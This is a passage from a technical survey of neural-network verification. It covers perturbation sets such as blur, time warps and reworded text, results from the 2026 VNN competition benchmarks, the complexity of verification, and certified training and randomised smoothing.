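Both x and F are fixed, so one linear layer is enough. For example, averaging each pixel of the edge row with its two neighbours gives 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. The edge detector's margin is then 0.8 − 2z/3, which never falls below 0.13, so the detector is robust to this blur at any strength. The perturbation set is only the straight line between the original and the filtered input, so a wider blur or one in another direction needs its own check.

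In a time warp, the value at position i comes from position i + z·c_i, where the offsets c_i are fixed in advance. The new position usually lies between two samples, so VeriS weights each sample by max(0, 1 − |k|), where k is its signed distance from that position. Few verifiers handle absolute values well, so VeriS writes the weight as ReLU(1 − ReLU(k) − ReLU(−k)), which uses three ReLUs for every pair of positions. A sound clip with 4,000 samples has 16 million pairs, so the extra layers contain 48 million ReLUs, compared with about 41,000 units in the speech network itself.

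Duong and colleagues tested VeriS on networks that recognise spoken commands, heart rhythms and images. They gave the verifier NeuralSAT 30 seconds for each filter problem and 60 seconds for each time-warp problem.

| Alteration | Problems | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 3,564 | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |
| Time warps | 1,944 | 947 | 0 | 997 |
| Total | 5,508 | 3,529 | 760 | 1,219 |

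The paper's abstract states that VeriS "successfully verifies 78%" of the specifications, but this figure includes the violations. NeuralSAT proved robustness in 64% of cases.

The results depend heavily on the strength of the alteration. With motion blur limited to z = 0.1, NeuralSAT proved 523 of 540 image problems. With z up to 1, it proved 202 and found violations in 294. It found no violations for time warps, which Duong and colleagues attribute to the warps preserving the signal's structure. However, it left more than half of the time-warp problems undecided, including 341 of the 360 with the strongest speech warps, so it may have missed counterexamples.

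The number of problems solved also depends on how the layers are written and what the verifier splits. With absolute values and separate layers for multiplication and addition, none of the 1,944 time-warp problems could be solved within the time limit. Merging those layers and replacing the absolute values with ReLUs made 947 of them solvable. On low-pass filters, which remove rapid changes from a signal, α,β-CROWN solved 95% of problems when it split the range of z and 39% when it split ReLUs.

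For comparison, Duong and colleagues also gave each input value its own range, wide enough for every filter whose weights lay within certain bounds. NeuralSAT then proved none of the 3,564 filter problems and reported violations in 3,546, all at inputs that the intended filter can't produce. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, as Duong and colleagues concede, their ranges may not be the tightest possible. On the straight line from x to F, each value only needs a range from x_i to F_i.

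### Camera motion and learned alterations

The 2026 verification competition included three benchmarks that express unusual alterations as ranges. The results below are α,β-CROWN's, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Values that vary | Instances | Proven | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom (camera motion) | 5,376 colour values | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Distribution shift (sheared digits) | 8 parameters of a generative network | 72 | 64 | 8 |
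| safeNLP (reworded sentences) | 30 coordinates of a sentence | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

MetaRoom concerns a robot's camera that moves slightly while a network identifies an object indoors. Its designers projected a dense three-dimensional scan of the room onto the camera image for a range of camera positions and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These ranges form the perturbation set.

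One number determines the camera's position, but the ranges let all 5,376 colour values vary independently, so no camera could take most of the images in the set. A proof still covers the real motion if the recorded ranges are complete. A violation is harder to interpret, because moving the camera may never produce the failing image. To keep the ranges narrow, the designers limited the motion to about 0.01 millimetres, or to rotations of about 0.00025°, which may well be less than a robot shakes when standing still.

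The distribution-shift benchmark instead keeps the shear parameters as network inputs. It places a generative network, trained to shear handwritten digits, in front of a digit classifier. The combined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are the pixels of the original image and stay fixed. The other eight describe the shear. Six tools solved every instance.

A proof that uses a generative network covers every image that network produces from the permitted parameters. If the generative network reproduces shearing inaccurately, the proof may not cover some sheared digits. Shearing has an exact formula, and Super-DeepG can certify it directly, so a generative network is more useful for changes that have no exact formula, such as fog or wear on a road sign.

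### Text

Text has no direct equivalent of a faint change in colour, because replacing one word with another is never gradual. But a network converts text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a verifier can work with ranges for those numbers.

Marco Casadio and colleagues designed safeNLP this way. One of its two networks detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other screens questions to a medical chatbot. For each query, they took a sentence that the network should recognise and generated variants with the same meaning. They made some variants by altering characters or words, and used a language model to rephrase others. A separate model converted each variant into 30 numbers, and the perturbation set was the smallest box containing all the results.

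The box contains infinitely many points, but there are only finitely many sentences of any given length, so almost none of the points correspond to a sentence. The 662 violations are therefore lists of 30 numbers on which the network fails, and they don't show that 662 sentences have a rewording that the network gets wrong. A proof covers all the variants the designers generated, but it covers a new rewording only if that rewording's embedding falls inside the box. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning.

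Each word in a sentence has a list of permitted substitutes, and a word-substitution certificate must cover every combination. A ten-word sentence with four substitutes per word has 5^10 versions, or almost ten million. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues, and separately Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, showed that interval bounds can cover all versions at once. For each word, the method encloses the embeddings of the original and its substitutes in a box, then propagates these boxes through the network.

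These boxes also contain points that match no word. Because those points are only part of the relaxation, they can prevent a proof but don't change which sentences are permitted, and anyone can check a suspected failure by running the network on the actual words. The guarantee doesn't cover rephrasing that changes the order or number of words, and it relies on the substitutes having the same meaning.

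Nagisetty and colleagues also used CGDTest on text, with a constraint on named entities, such as the names of people and places. They report a success rate of 73%. This constraint is easier to interpret than a box of embeddings because it applies to recognisable parts of a sentence. CGDTest is a search, so the remaining 27% of cases are "unknown".

### Proofs about likely inputs

All the checks so far start from one original input. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) aims to verify robustness in general. It restricts the proof to inputs that resemble the training data rather than covering every possible input, because most possible images are meaningless noise.

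They do this with a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns points from a simple probability distribution into realistic data. It is unrelated to the flow constraint, which moves pixels.

VeriFlow has to meet three requirements to be useful for verification:

- **The likely points have a simple shape.** In the simple distribution, a point's probability density depends only on its L1 or L-infinity norm and falls as the norm grows. The most likely points therefore form a norm ball, which linear inequalities can describe.
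- **Likely points become likely images.** The flow changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, so if one point is more likely than another, the image made from it is also more likely.
- **Ordinary verifiers can read the network.** The flow consists of linear layers and ReLUs. A typical step leaves z1 unchanged and replaces z2 with z2 + t(z1), where t is a small ReLU network. Subtracting t(z1) undoes the step.

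The property to prove is that, for every likely image, all images within distance ε of it receive the same label. The norm ball is connected and the flow is continuous, so the likely images also form a connected region. If the classifier assigned two labels within that region, the property would fail near the boundary between them. The property can therefore hold only if every likely image gets the same label, so it makes sense for a flow trained on a single class.

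Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow on handwritten zeros and used Marabou to check a small classifier. A proof for ε = 0.001 took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 separate checks of single images. The test set contains around 1,000 zeros, so one general proof could be faster than checking each zero separately. For ε = 0.1, where the classifier was not robust, finding a counterexample took about as long as 23 separate Marabou searches.

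These times are optimistic. Marabou behaved erratically with several networks in one query, so the runs covered only a small box containing less than 1% of the likely region. The flow was also imperfect, as only about half of its 784 dimensions passed a test of whether positive and negative values were equally common. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the learned region contains the likely zeros but probably some unlikely images too. The unlikely images make a proof harder to obtain but don't invalidate it. However, a counterexample might be one of them.

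### Validity rules outside images

A photograph usually remains a valid image after small changes to its pixels, but the values in other kinds of data often have to obey rules. Suppose a network detects attacks in internet traffic from records that list the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. In a record with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, the average must be 500 bytes. If each value can change by up to 10%, the perturbation set includes a record with 9 packets, 5,500 bytes and an average of 450. No traffic can produce this record, because 9 packets totaling 5,500 bytes have an average size of about 611.

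An extra layer can keep such records out by computing the average from the other two values, or the query can include the constraint that packets times average equals bytes. If a field, such as protocol type, has only a few possible values, a verifier can check each one separately. An attack can recompute the dependent values after every step.

As with MetaRoom, a proof that ignores these rules remains valid, but a counterexample may be impossible in practice. In another benchmark from the 2026 competition, for example, networks predict how to run a power grid, and the benchmark's designers note that their changes to the electricity demand don't exactly match physical laws. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and found violations in six. The proofs hold for all realistic demands within the ranges, but each violation must still be checked to see whether the demand could occur.

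### What VNN-LIB can express

Version 1.0 of the query language VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input and one output. In competition queries, the input part is one or more boxes, and the output part combines linear inequalities with "and" and "or".

Some designers worked around these limits by changing the network. In a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing system, the output had to stay close to a linear function of the input. Version 1.0 could not express a relation between input and output, so the designers added a connection that copied the input to the output. The power-grid designers moved sines and cosines into their networks for a similar reason. For properties involving several networks, users merged the networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the verified file is then no longer the one in use, and that the verifier can't detect that two parts are copies of the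 same network.

Version 2.0 makes several of these workarounds unnecessary. A query can now involve:

- several networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs
- two copies of the same network, or two networks with the same structure and different weights
- values inside a network, such as the output of a hidden layer
- conditions that combine inputs and outputs, including products of two variables

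Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear conditions among the new features of version 2.0, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so each tool accepted its own variant of the language, which may partly explain the difference. Version 2.0 defines addition, subtraction and multiplication precisely but still has no sine or cosine, so the power-grid networks would need their extra layers in this version too.

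Many physical conditions can be written directly as constraints that include products of variables. For example, a car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a can stop within distance d only if v² is at most 2·a·d. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. A verifier can bound v² between straight lines over a narrow range of speeds, much as it does for a sigmoid, and split the range if the bounds are too loose.

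### Relations between several runs

A relational property compares the outputs of two or more runs. Monotonicity, for example, requires that the output not fall when one input rises and the others stay the same. Equivalence requires a network to give nearly the same outputs before and after retraining or compression.

In the small network, the score of A is ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The score never falls as x1 rises, because neither term falls. It is not monotonic in x2, because raising x2 from −1 to 0 with x1 = 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. A counterexample to monotonicity is therefore a pair of inputs, here (0, −1) and (0, 0).

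To prove monotonicity in x1, a verifier needs two copies of the network and must track how they are related. If it bounds each copy separately, both scores range from 0 to 2, and it can prove only that the score falls by at most 2. Zonotopes can avoid this loss of precision because values in both copies can share parameters. PyRAT's developers say this feature lets their tool handle the new kinds of query.

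Four benchmarks in the 2026 competition, with 50 instances each, used only version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues' report doesn't describe them. Judging by their names, three cover a nonlinear cruise-control problem, a comparison of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, and monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. The fourth, whose name suggests a network with several kinds of input, had a counterexample in every instance. The table below covers the other three. Each cell gives the number of instances proven, then the number violated, and a dash means the tool has no result.

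| Tool | Nonlinear cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 / 16 | 46 / 4 | 0 / 50 |
| vibecheck | 32 / 17 | 34 / 4 | 0 / 50 |
| PyRAT | 32 / 17 | 40 / 0 | 0 / 50 |
| CORA | – | 28 / 4 | 0 / 47 |
| n2v | 23 / 16 | – | – |
| NNV | 18 / 1 | – | 0 / 50 |

The other seven tools have no results on any of the three. On cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 instances and two other tools found 17 violations. That adds up to 51, so tools must have earned points for both verdicts on at least one of the 50 instances. This is likely because the competition accepts counterexamples that narrowly miss the failure condition.

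The tools differ most clearly in the number of proofs on the isomorphic benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 46 instances and CORA proved 28. Abu Zaid and colleagues had used only Marabou for their query about likely inputs because α,β-CROWN did not support that kind of specification, so α,β-CROWN's support for relational queries appears to have improved quickly. The monotonic benchmark is of little use for comparing proofs, because all 50 instances have a counterexample and four of the tools found every one.

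## Why verification gets harder as networks grow

A larger network slows an attack roughly in proportion to its size, because each step still takes one forward and one backward pass. A proof can take exponentially longer, depending on the number of unstable ReLUs, the number of inputs that vary, the depth of the network and the operations it uses. The number of parameters, the usual measure of a network's size, is a poor predictor of proof time on its own.

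### Hiding a logic problem in a network

Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, since a polynomial-time method for any one of them would lead to a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

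Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Specifying which ReLUs are active at a counterexample makes the network linear, so a linear program can quickly check whether the counterexample exists. The opposite question, whether the network is robust, is coNP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that coNP-complete problems also have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

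The hardness proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses a conversion of this kind. For v variables and c clauses, Ladner and colleagues describe a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. The following construction fits their description:

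- Each variable becomes an input x_i between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- Each clause gets one ReLU. For "x1 or x2 or not x3" it is ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3)), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of all clause ReLUs, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true.
- Each variable also gets two ReLUs that compute ReLU(x_i) − 2·ReLU(x_i − 1/2). The result is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.
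- The output y2 is the sum of these results, so it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The query is whether any input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. Such an input exists exactly when the 3-SAT formula has a solution, so a verifier that could answer every such query in polynomial time could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The network needs y2 to rule out inputs that are neither true nor false. If every input is 1/2, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, all clause ReLUs are zero, and y1 is 1 for any formula. A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately can't exclude this input. The linear upper bound for ReLU(x_i − 1/2) is x_i/2, so the relaxed network can output x_i − 2·(x_i/2) = 0 for any x_i. Unless the verifier splits the problem into cases, it must return "unknown" for every formula without a solution.

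*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof, the one showing that the problem is in NP and the one showing that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. It also showed that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

NP-completeness doesn't make every instance hard. The SAT ReLU benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 formulas, and α,β-CROWN proved many of them unsatisfiable in under a second.

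### What complexity theory rules out

A sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks can run in polynomial time if and only if P equals NP. Most researchers believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. Even if they differ, the running time need not be exponential, and the networks people actually train could be easier to verify than the worst case.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. For example, a fast method that always came within a factor of ten would have to return zero when the true maximum is zero and a positive number when it is positive. It would therefore decide whether the output can exceed zero, which is itself NP-hard.

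Networks with few inputs can be easier to verify. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first hidden layer divides the input plane along a line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs therefore has at most 5,051 linear regions, although 100 ReLUs have about 10^30 combinations of states. A verifier could solve one linear program per region. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) used this idea to verify networks with one hidden layer, and two-level lattice networks, in time polynomial in the number of neurons when everything else, including the number of inputs, is fixed.

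The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs and layers. For d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer, it is on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, this formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51.

Froese and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can confine the effect of d on its running time to a separate factor, as in 2^d times a polynomial in the network's size. This holds even for networks with a single hidden layer. They also showed that going through the regions one by one is essentially optimal if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, says roughly that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

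Froese and colleagues proved that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers can grow. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) shows how depth creates complexity. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it to its own output gives two peaks, and applying it a third time gives four. Applying it 20 times takes only 40 ReLUs but produces more than a million linear pieces.

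The networks constructed to prove that exact verification is hard use carefully chosen weights, which trained networks don't have. However, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the problem stays hard when random noise is added to the weights.

### Unstable ReLUs and the number of cases

In practice, a complete verifier spends much of its time splitting the problem into cases. A network with n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases. At a million cases per second, a tool would need about one second for 20 unstable ReLUs and 36 years for 50. Tools seldom have to check every case, because one bound can settle many at once. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a bound can also show that a ReLU needs no split.

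The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the perturbation set as well as the network. In the small network from earlier sections, both ReLUs receive 1 at the input (1, 0). If each input can change by up to 0.4, the ReLUs receive between 0.2 and 1.8. Both are always active, so the network is linear over this range and one calculation gives the exact answer. If each input can change by up to 0.6, the ReLUs receive between −0.2 and 2.2, and both are unstable. In a large network, the same increase can make thousands of ReLUs unstable.

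### Relaxation errors build up with depth

Tight bounds reduce the need for splitting, but bounds tend to get looser with every layer. Suppose the small network had another layer with the unit h3 = ReLU(A − 2.5). On the original square, A never exceeds 2, so h3 is always zero. But the linear bounds only show that A is at most 3, so the verifier must treat h3 as unstable and allow it to reach 0.5. If the following layer multiplies h3 by 10, the error grows to 5.

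The weights of later layers can amplify errors from earlier ones. These errors also widen the input ranges of later ReLUs, which makes more units look unstable and loosens their relaxations. For an unstable ReLU with inputs from l to u, the linear upper bound is too high by up to −l·u/(u − l). If l and u both double, so does this error.

In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues tested whether better calculations could remove most of this looseness. They showed that a large family of fast verifiers, including those based on linear bounds, can't do better than a linear program that encloses each ReLU in its own triangle. They then solved that program exactly for a range of networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the proofs and the results of PGD attacks. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

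Relaxing several ReLUs together can overcome this barrier, as it does for the small network, but Yuhao Mao and colleagues proved that even the best joint relaxation of any fixed number of neurons and layers is inexact for some networks. Unlike the NP-hardness results, these limits don't depend on whether P differs from NP.

Cutting planes can also tighten the bounds, and some verifiers get them from general-purpose mixed-integer solvers. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) points out that these solvers scale too poorly to help with large networks, and derives the cutting planes from the verifier's own search instead.

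### The computation behind each bound

Even a single round of bounds takes far more computation than an attack step. The networks in the competition's CORA benchmark have seven hidden layers of 250 units. To bound one hidden unit by back-substitution, a verifier works backwards from that unit to the input, once for the lower bound and once for the upper bound. Each pass covers about half the network on average, so bounding all 1,750 hidden units takes work comparable to 1,750 full backward passes. A PGD attack with 100 steps needs only 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

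As a network grows, the computation needed for verification increases faster than that needed for an attack. Doubling both the width and the number of layers multiplies the computation for an attack step by about 8 and that for a round of bounds by about 32. Optimising the slopes of the linear bounds repeats much of this work, and splitting the problem into cases can too. Verifiers save time by skipping units that a faster method has shown to be stable and by reusing hidden-layer bounds from one case to the next. Interval bounds take about as much computation as two forward passes, but they are the loosest.

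Verification can also run out of memory. VGG-16 takes only about 0.55 GB to store, but each of its last convolutional layers has 100,352 units, and its input has 150,528 values. If all the inputs vary, a full table for one of these layers, with a coefficient for every pair of unit and input value, has 15 billion entries and takes up 60 GB. The GPUs in the 2026 competition have 24 GB. A tool can process the units in smaller groups, but this takes more time.

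### Attention and other nonlinear operations

A ReLU depends on one number and becomes linear after a single split. Attention layers in a Transformer, by contrast, multiply two quantities that both change with the input. They multiply "queries" by "keys" to compute scores, use softmax to turn the scores into weights, and multiply the weights by another set of values.

Products of two variables are hard to enclose tightly. If x and y each range from −1 to 1, the tightest convex enclosure of x·y allows any value from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. Splitting the ranges into smaller parts reduces this error but never removes it. Dividing each range into ten equal parts reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.01, but creates 100 cases for a single product.

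Softmax causes a different problem because each of its outputs depends on all the scores. Suppose two scores, z1 and z2, each lie between −1 and 1. The weight given to the first is exp(z1)/(exp(z1) + exp(z2)), which ranges from 0.12 to 0.88. If a verifier bounds the numerator and denominator separately, it gets a range of 0.07 to 3.69, although a weight cannot exceed 1. Rewriting the formula as 1/(1 + exp(z2 − z1)) gives the exact range in this example. Verifiers therefore need special rules for softmax, and the resulting bounds still go into further multiplications.

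The competition's vision-transformer benchmark shows how much designers have to simplify such networks. Its two image classifiers have only two or three layers, with three attention heads each. They also use batch normalisation, which is linear once training is over, instead of layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that varies with the input.

### Parameter count is a poor guide

The following table compares five benchmarks from the 2026 competition. "Solved" includes both proofs and violations.

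| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 10 minutes | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
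| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | about 30 seconds | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, but only 123 of 200 for vision transformers that have less than a thousandth as many parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, a surprising result for a tool that came tenth overall.

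The VGG-16 properties range from altering a single pixel to altering all 150,528 input values. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, so a single pixel can influence only 576 of that layer's 3.2 million units. In the second layer it can influence 1,600. The verifier doesn't need to relax or split the other units in these layers because their values don't change. For properties that alter more pixels, a small enough radius also leaves most ReLUs stable, but Ladner and colleagues don't give the radius.

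In the transformer benchmark, all 3,072 colour values of an image can change by up to 1/255. The designers removed every image that a method similar to CROWN could easily verify, and every image for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the 200 images used, but this is its share of images that neither simple method could settle, not of ordinary images. The tools also had only a twelfth of the average time allowed for VGG-16.

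This comparison therefore can't show how much harder a transformer is to verify than a convolutional network under equal conditions. But a verifier can still prove a narrow enough property of a network with 138 million parameters. The lattice networks support the same conclusion. The largest have 67 million parameters, but many are zero, and with only two inputs a verifier can split the input region into small boxes.

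The drone benchmark has only 275 parameters. It tests whether a controller stays stable over ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but no other tool proved any.

Width has no consistent effect either. On CIFAR-10 networks built with certified training, α,β-CROWN timed out more than twice as often for the wider network as for the standard one at ε = 2/255, but about equally often at 8/255. Timeouts were much rarer at 8/255, even though the perturbation sets were larger. Each network was trained for the radius at which it was tested, and training for a larger radius probably makes more ReLUs stable.

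### The same function with more unstable ReLUs

Benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of unstable ReLUs. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, changes the number of unstable ReLUs without changing the network's outputs. In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), they used it to make existing problems harder to verify.

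The tool replaces a stable ReLU with three others. In their example, a ReLU receives an input z between 3 and 7, so it is always active and outputs z. ReluSplitter picks a number inside this range, here 4.5, and uses the identity

z = ReLU(z − 4.5) − ReLU(4.5 − z) + 4.5

Both new ReLUs are unstable, because z can be above or below 4.5. A third ReLU combines their outputs and gives exactly the original value. The change increases the number of unstable ReLUs in the example network from two to four, which raises the maximum number of cases from 4 to 16. Some of these cases can't occur, since the two new ReLUs are never active together, but a verifier that relaxes each one separately doesn't use this fact. At z = 4.5, its upper bound on the combined output is about 5.44 instead of 4.5.

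The new network is also larger, which alone could slow a verifier, so Li and Nguyen built control networks with the same number of extra units but chose weights that kept those units stable. They started from problems that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes and tripled the time limit for the modified versions. The table shows verification times as multiples of the time for the original network.

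| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
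| CIFAR-10, residual | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

In most rows, the extra units barely slow verification if they are stable, but slow it considerably if they are unstable. The means are much higher than the medians because many of the problems were trivial and most of their time went to loading the network. On harder problems, the time limit hides part of the slowdown. When Li and Nguyen reran 55 timed-out CIFAR-10 cases with a 20-minute limit, the verifiers solved only seven. All of these problems had taken less than two minutes in their original form.

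Two results don't fit the pattern. On the residual networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on some of the controls, although it quickly solved both the original and the ReluSplitter versions. This may be a quirk of how it handles that structure. On ACAS Xu, ReluSplitter had almost no effect on α,β-CROWN, probably because ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs.

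ReluSplitter problems also formed a benchmark in the 2026 competition, where α,β-CROWN and vibecheck both solved all 120 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 96 and found violations in the other 24. SuperSimple, which never splits, found the same number of violations but proved only 28. Extra unstable ReLUs don't hinder an attack, because the network still computes the same function and its gradients are the same almost everywhere.

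## What can be certified about large networks

When researchers can't prove a property of a large network directly, they have four alternatives, each with a tradeoff. They can train the network to be easier to verify, certify a version of it that is averaged over random noise, limit the claim to random inputs, or split the proof into smaller ones.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. The simplest version uses interval bounds and computes the loss for each training image as follows:

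1. Bound every logit over the perturbation set.
2. Combine the lowest possible logit of the true label with the highest possible logits of all other labels.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of this combination.

For the small network with b = 2.5, the combination is a logit of 2.5 for y, 4 for A and 1 for C, which gives a loss of 1.74. No input in the square produces these logits, and the highest loss in the square is 0.60.

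Training could lower the interval loss by halving the weights that lead into the two hidden units. The upper bound on A would then fall from 4 to 2, and intervals alone would prove the network robust. But the network would also respond less to inputs that belong to class A. At (2, 0), A's score would drop from 4 to 2, so the network would now label this input y.

The interval loss penalises failures that can't occur, while the loss on an adversarial example can miss failures that do. The true worst case lies between the two. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) therefore mixes them in a method called MTL-IBP:

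loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure interval training. In the small network, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 1.17. A low α reduces accuracy less but may leave the intervals too loose for a proof, so researchers certify the network with a tighter verifier such as α,β-CROWN. A variant called Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the two losses instead. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that the losses in this family give roughly the same certified accuracy.

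Training a network for certification lowers its ordinary accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained networks with the main methods and averaged three runs of each. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, pure interval training reached 98.55% ordinary and 93.82% certified accuracy, so little ordinary accuracy was lost. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, TAPS, which uses interval bounds in the early layers and an attack in the later ones, reached 49.82% ordinary and 34.89% certified accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

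Certified training shapes a network's weights during training, so it can't certify a finished network without retraining it. The hardest dataset in *CTBENCH* is TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide.

### Randomised smoothing on ImageNet

Randomised smoothing, which certifies the noise-averaged classifier, works on much larger models, but its certificates are poor if the network classifies noisy images badly.

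Hadi Salman and colleagues solved this problem in 2020 by placing a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The mathematics still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together are another classifier. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise, as the denoiser. Without retraining either network, they certified 71% of ImageNet images against changes of Euclidean length 0.5. The two networks together have more than 800 million parameters.

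The diffusion model estimates the noise in an image and subtracts it. The result is the original image plus σ times the error in the estimate, so stronger noise leaves larger errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found, on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, that the denoised images moved further from the originals as σ grew. They then used a search like PGD to find the noise that misled the classifier most after denoising, and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified accuracy so far for L2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

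An L2 radius of 0.5 is small for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The image has 196,608 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.3/255. An L2 ball would need a radius of 13.9 to contain the usual L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests noise levels up to σ = 2, where the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples per image is 7.6.

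Sampling also limits how many images researchers can certify. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses 250 ImageNet images, one from each of 250 of the 1,000 classes. At 100,000 noisy copies per image, even 250 images would require 25 million runs of the diffusion model and the classifier. A certified accuracy of around 70% measured on 250 images has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

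*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation of how the noise passes through a linear approximation of the network near the image. This makes certification almost ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an L1 radius of 3, while the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. But the real network isn't linear, so these figures are guarantees only to the extent that the method also bounds the approximation error.

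### Probabilities over sampled inputs

Conformal methods leave the original network unchanged but do not provide certainty about the worst input. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies them to segmentation networks, which label every pixel in an image, for example as road or pedestrian.

Certifying each pixel separately doesn't work well here, because the chances of error add up. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the combined chance for 1,000 pixels could be as high as 100%. Hashemi and colleagues instead enclose all outputs at once:

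1. Run the network on random inputs from the perturbation set and build a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the outputs.
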